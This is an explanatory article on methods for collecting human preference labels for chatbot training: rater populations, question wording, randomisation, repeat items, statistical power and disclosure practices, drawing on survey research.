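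Experts also need explicit criteria. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people who collect expert preferences often leave the criteria open and expect a reward model to learn them from the experts' choices. But even experts may take shortcuts when judging citations. The paper suggests clearer rubrics and reading tools that show the relevant passage of a cited source.

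Defining the population means comparing the labellers with the people whose preferences the developer wants to know. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter give the example of a cyclist who is annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes. She may be more likely than others to accept a job labelling photographs of possible violations, and to see violations in them. More labels from people like her would not remove this bias.

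Weighting can correct some of the mismatch between raters and users. If a group makes up half of the users but a fifth of the raters, the developer can give each of its labels a weight of 2.5 and every other label a weight of 0.625. By the standard formula for weighted samples, 10,000 labels then give about as much precision as 6,400 unweighted ones. The correction works only if the developer has recorded the characteristics that affect both who takes the job and how they choose, and these may not include age and sex.

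### Piloting the wording

Survey researchers use *cognitive interviews* to find out how people understand a question. *The Serendiptionnaire* (2026), which presents a questionnaire about serendipity, describes the two main techniques. In think-aloud, the person reads the question aloud and explains how she arrives at an answer. In probing, the interviewer asks about particular words or steps. A chatbot developer could show someone the two replies to the user whose father has just died, ask which is more helpful, and ask what she took "helpful" to mean.

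The interviewer can use the results either to document how people interpret the question (a *descriptive* approach) or to change the question until they interpret it as the researcher intends (a *reparative* approach). The reparative approach suits a developer who already knows what the question should measure, such as factual accuracy. It needs more care when the aim is to learn what people value, because a researcher could keep revising until people give the answers she expected. She should revise the question only when people misunderstand it, not when they understand it and disagree.

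These pilots are small. For the survey in *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (2025), Google tested one set of questions on nine software engineers and another on eight. If one rater in ten misreads a question, nine interviews have a 61% chance of including someone who does, and 20 have an 88% chance. Interviews are therefore good at finding common misreadings, but measuring how much a wording changes raters' choices requires a randomised comparison.

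No study has tested whether cognitive interviews improve preference data. The case for them rests on their record in surveys and on evidence that raters interpret words such as "helpful" differently.

### Auditing the candidates

By auditing a trial batch of candidate responses, a developer can find missing kinds of response and estimate how precisely the finished dataset could measure each preference. If 1% of 10,000 pairs compare a religious reply with a secular one, she will have 100 labels on that difference and a margin of error of about ten percentage points. If only 0.1% do, she will have ten labels and a margin of about 31 points, so she will learn almost nothing about that preference.

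If an important difference is too rare among the pairs, the researcher can change how the candidates are sampled, for example by generating them together. Someone should also read a sample of the pairs, because an automated audit can miss differences.

### Randomising what should not matter

Software can randomize which response appears on the left, at no extra cost. The order of queries matters too. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe a *contrast effect*, in which a very hateful post makes the next one seem milder, and an experiment in which people flagged fewer tweets as they went on. If every rater sees the queries in the same order, these effects always fall on the same items. Randomizing the order for each rater spreads the effects across items but doesn't remove them.

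Eckman, Plank and Kreuter consider random ordering incompatible with active query selection, because a program decides which items come next. The conflict is smaller when the program picks several hundred pairs at once, because the developer can shuffle each batch for each rater. Earlier batches will still differ from later ones.

The developer can also randomly assign each rater to one of two wordings of the question. This is the only one of the eight steps that measures how much the wording affects raters' choices.

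The screen should not show information that could reveal where an answer came from or how popular it was. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 people compared AI-written answers with real answers from an online platform. The researchers hid the vote counts, dates and authors' names, and randomised which side each answer appeared on.

### Allowing "no preference"

Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether "don't know" is a valid answer or an excuse not to think. In one labelling experiment that Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe, half of the raters had this option. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. This is somewhat reassuring, but the raters were labelling single items. Ties can be far more common when people compare two chatbot responses, as in the experiment where participants marked 31% of pairs as equal.

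The research-report project forbade ties and relied on a majority vote among at least three raters to handle ambiguous comparisons. But a majority vote can amplify a bias when raters have no preference. If three such raters each pick the longer report 60% of the time, the longer report wins the vote 65% of the time, and the dataset records a clear winner even though no rater preferred either report.

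A better screen offers "no preference" and "can't judge" as separate answers. A developer who wants judgments on several criteria also has to decide how many to show at once. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), a study of street images, showing all six criteria together tired participants and made the screen harder to use. The researchers switched to three randomly chosen criteria per pair, each with a slider whose midpoint meant no preference.

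### Repeat items and overlapping raters

Repeat items show how often a rater gives the same answer twice, and overlap shows how often two raters agree. The two are more informative together. Let $p_i$ be the chance that rater $i$ picks response A from a certain pair. If her two answers are independent, she agrees with herself with probability $p_i^2+(1-p_i)^2$. Averaging this over raters and subtracting the chance that two randomly chosen raters agree leaves

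$$\text{agreement with oneself}-\text{agreement between raters}=2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

The right-hand side measures how much people's preferences differ from one another. For example, if every rater picks A 90% of the time, raters agree with themselves and with each other 82% of the time. If half of them pick A 90% of the time and the other half 10%, they still agree with themselves 82% of the time, but with each other only 50%. A developer with repeats alone would see 82% in both cases and couldn't tell them apart. With overlap alone, she couldn't tell the divided population from one that was choosing at random.

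Repeated questions should come in a later session, because a rater who remembers her first answer may copy it. Half of them should keep the responses on their original sides and half should swap them, so that the developer can tell a position effect from general inconsistency. The developer can't avoid this test by choosing consistent raters in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in their inconsistency measure, although that measure may partly reflect raters' strictness.

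Repeats and overlap still can't show whether annotators disagree because their preferences differ or because they read the question differently. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends asking whether clearer instructions could resolve a disagreement before treating it as a real difference in judgment. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical version of this check. It estimates whether labels behave as if everyone shared one correct answer or as if individuals had their own, which helps a developer decide whether to average them.

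### Recording everything shown

For each query, the record should include the exact wording, both responses and their positions, the permitted answers, the time of each action and an anonymous identifier for the rater. It should also include the candidate responses that no rater saw, the settings used to generate them, and the pair's probability of being selected. Most corrections for an uneven mix of comparisons depend on these details, and a developer can't reconstruct them later.

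Survey researchers use the term *paradata* for records of how someone answered a question. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) collected unusually detailed paradata on preferences. They blurred the text of 1,000 response pairs from the HH-RLHF dataset, and 300 people revealed it by moving the mouse. Three people judged each pair. Raters went back to text they had already read in 54% of trials. They returned to the response they eventually chose in 38% of trials and to the one they rejected in 25%.

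Raters who reread a response agreed with other raters more often, while longer reading times and reading paths were associated with lower agreement. The second result fits the drift-diffusion model, in which close decisions take longer. Raters also tended to skip the later parts of responses, which could help explain why responses with strong openings win. These are correlations, and blurring the text may change how people read, so a developer shouldn't use them to discard slow raters, but could use the reading records to find pairs that nobody read to the end.

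Detailed records can conflict with privacy. The French government's comparison website, compar:IA, requires no account and keeps only short-term session identifiers. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it easier for people to take part but limits what researchers know about them. Nobody can link one person's votes across visits, so researchers can't retest the same person or estimate individual tastes over time. With paid raters, they can do both by using a random code in place of each person's name.

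### A budget for 10,000 comparisons

A developer who can afford 10,000 labels might divide them as follows.

| Use | Labels | Different pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons, judged once | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Pairs that the same rater judges twice | 1,000 | 500 |
| Pairs judged once under each of two wordings, by different raters | 1,000 | 500 |
| Pairs judged by five raters | 1,000 | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,200 |

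The checks reduce the number of different pairs by 18%, but a reward model can still learn from the extra labels.

If raters change their answer on 20% of the 500 repeated pairs, the standard error of that rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{500}}\approx0.018$$

or 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 3.5 points. This is precise enough to distinguish an inconsistency rate of 20% from one of 30%. The rate of agreement between raters on the 200 shared pairs has a standard error of at most 2.1 points.

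For the wording test, the developer has to choose an outcome in advance, such as how often people pick the longer response. With 500 labels per wording, the smallest shift that she has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level is

$$(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.25}{500}}\approx0.089$$

or about nine points. This assumes that every pair splits raters evenly. Using the same 500 pairs for both wordings helps if some pairs are lopsided. If half of them split raters 90 to 10, for example, the detectable shift falls to about seven points.

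Nine points is a large effect. A layout that moved a response's share from 48% to 53% would reverse the result, but this test would have only about a 35% chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, the developer would need about 1,570 labels per wording, and the two wordings together would use almost a third of the budget. A small project can therefore rule out severe wording effects but not moderate ones. Developers could need fewer labels each if they published their wording tests and pooled the results, although an effect found with one group of raters may not apply to another.

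### Why clustering by rater weakens the figures

Both calculations assume that the labels are independent, but labels from one person tend to resemble each other, as in the driving-game experiments. With $m$ labels per rater and a correlation $\rho$ between them, the variance grows by a factor that survey researchers call the *design effect*:

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Standard errors and detectable shifts grow by its square root. The next table assumes a correlation of 0.05.

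| Labels per rater in the test | Raters per group of 500 | Standard error of a 20% inconsistency rate | Detectable wording shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1.8 points | 9 points |
| 10 | 50 | 2.2 points | 11 points |
| 50 | 10 | 3.3 points | 16 points |

The developer should therefore spread the checks across as many raters as possible. She could also show each rater both wordings, so that personal tastes largely cancel out. But the first wording may then influence how raters read the second.

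Large datasets can contain few independent opinions. In *The urban right to AI*, 18 people made 42,235 comparisons. With a correlation of 0.05 between answers from the same person, these provide about as much information about a wider population as 360 independent answers, and more comparisons from the same 18 people would hardly raise that number. They are still very informative about the 18 participants. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, all 100 participants judged all 400 pairs, which is excellent for studying disagreement but takes 40,000 judgments to cover few pairs. Zhang and colleagues spread the work on Community Alignment over 3,603 raters, none of whom completed more than 249 conversations.

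Clustering also matters for published results. Kern and colleagues report that people labelled significantly more tweets as hate speech when that question came first on each tweet (29.6%) than when it came second (28.2%). Their test statistic is 5.93. Treating all 17,950 labels as independent gives about 2.1, and a correlation of 0.05 between labels from the same rater would lower this to 1.1, which is not significant. Matching the labels tweet by tweet may explain some of the difference between 5.93 and 2.1. The gaps of about seven points between the most different layouts remain clear after adjusting for the correlation within raters.

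### What datasets and laboratories disclose

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured what researchers report about human labelling. A language model extracted details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published at major language-technology venues between 2018 and 2025. On a test set, the model agreed with the final human answers about as well as two people agreed with each other.

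| Detail | Tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited raters | 90.4% |
| Raters' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Published guidelines | 34.1% |
| Raters' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training of raters | 18.7% |

Readers can usually learn who the raters were and how much they labelled, but they can read the instructions in only a third of cases. The true rates may be lower, because the researchers searched for papers that mention human labelling in the title or abstract. A team may also train its raters without reporting it, so a missing detail doesn't prove that the team skipped the step.

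In 2022, the field's main association introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data collection. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting did not improve substantially right away, and that it improved more slowly afterwards than before. They recommend that every paper report at least recruitment, the number of raters and items, raters per item, training, expertise, language proficiency, pay, quality control and the guidelines. Papers on preference data also need to report details such as how the candidates were paired and whether their order was random.

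Some recent datasets come close to that standard. Zhang and colleagues published the exact instructions for Community Alignment, which told raters to follow their own opinion instead of an external rubric, and described a training phase where raters could ask questions. The compar:IA team publishes its data continuously and has an open-source interface, but the site's visitors are volunteers, many of whom come through schools and universities, so the population is hard to define. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used preference datasets still lack repeat items, varied wordings and time records.

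Companies disclose less about their current models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, including one on the instructions given to data workers. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New indicators and newly included companies may explain part of the fall, but most of the companies scored in both years also went down. Training data was one of the most opaque areas. IBM's score of 95 shows that a high level of disclosure is possible, at least for a company that sells mainly to businesses.

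D'Alonzo and colleagues read OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards and concluded that outsiders cannot use them to evaluate whose values the deployed systems reflect. OpenAI used to be more open. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter praise five papers for their transparency about labelling, including OpenAI's on InstructGPT and Anthropic's on HH-RLHF, but all five date from 2022 or earlier. Contracts are one obstacle to publishing the data. According to Lambert, vendors' default terms often prohibit customers from releasing the data they have bought.

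Pollsters had similar reasons for secrecy. In 2014 the American Association for Public Opinion Research launched an initiative whose members agree to disclose their question wording, answer order, recruitment and weighting. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter report that member firms have since produced more accurate polls than other firms. Careful firms may be more willing to join, so this is weak evidence that disclosure itself improves accuracy. The initiative does show that companies can publish their questions and stay in business.

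### Cost and delay

The checks in the budget use 1,800 labels that could have gone to new pairs. At Lambert's prices, that is about $1,800 for cheap labels and $18,000 for expensive ones. Interviewing twenty people for an hour each, at the $28 to $90 an hour that Zhang and colleagues' vendor set, would add between $560 and $1,800, plus the interviewer's time. This is a burden for a small academic team, but a company with a $500,000 contract can expect to lose more than this on discarded early batches. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest starting with small sets of repeats and targeted checks, though they acknowledge that nobody knows the minimum needed to improve the data.

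Time may be harder to find than money. Survey teams can spend weeks or months testing questions, while a typical small preference contract delivers all its data in six weeks. The candidate responses have to come from a recent version of the model, so a long delay makes them less useful. But the question and the screen don't depend on the newest model, so a developer can test them on older responses while the next model is in training, then use the contract's early calibration weeks to check whether the results carry over.

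### Whether human labels still matter

Developers now get much of their training signal from checkable answers and AI feedback. *Decoding Alignment* also describes a move to deliberative alignment, in which reasoning models learn from curated synthetic examples without people writing the reasoning. If this continues, collecting human comparisons carefully will affect a smaller part of training.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that developers still rely on human feedback for safety training, personalisation and evaluation, though they accept that it may become less central. Each human label can also have more influence when there are fewer of them. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 human comparisons to choose between two AI judges, then has the chosen judge label a million pairs. If the wording of the human question favoured long answers, the developer may pick the judge that shares this bias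 and spread it to the whole dataset. AI judges need documentation too, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting the exact model version, instructions and sampling settings.

### The missing proof of better models

No published experiment has compared a chatbot trained on data from a full protocol of this kind with one trained on ordinary data of the same cost. Kern and colleagues come closest with a randomised design, but they varied only the layout and had no independent standard for deciding which model was right.

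Some of the steps do not need this proof. Repeat items and a second wording help find errors, and a developer who learns that a wording moves choices by ten points knows not to report a 53% majority as the public's preference. She would need evidence to decide whether to also pay for interviews and overlap to get a better product. They may not be worth the money if most pairs have a clearly better response, because careful and careless collection may then lead to nearly the same chatbot.

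Testing this would cost less than many of the datasets. A developer could randomly assign raters to the two protocols, give both the same prompts and budget, and train the same starting model on each dataset. People who were not raters would then use both chatbots for their own tasks. The developer would need about 2,200 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a win rate of 53%. Because the evaluation would also depend on a question, she should ask it in more than one wording and record whether people completed their tasks.
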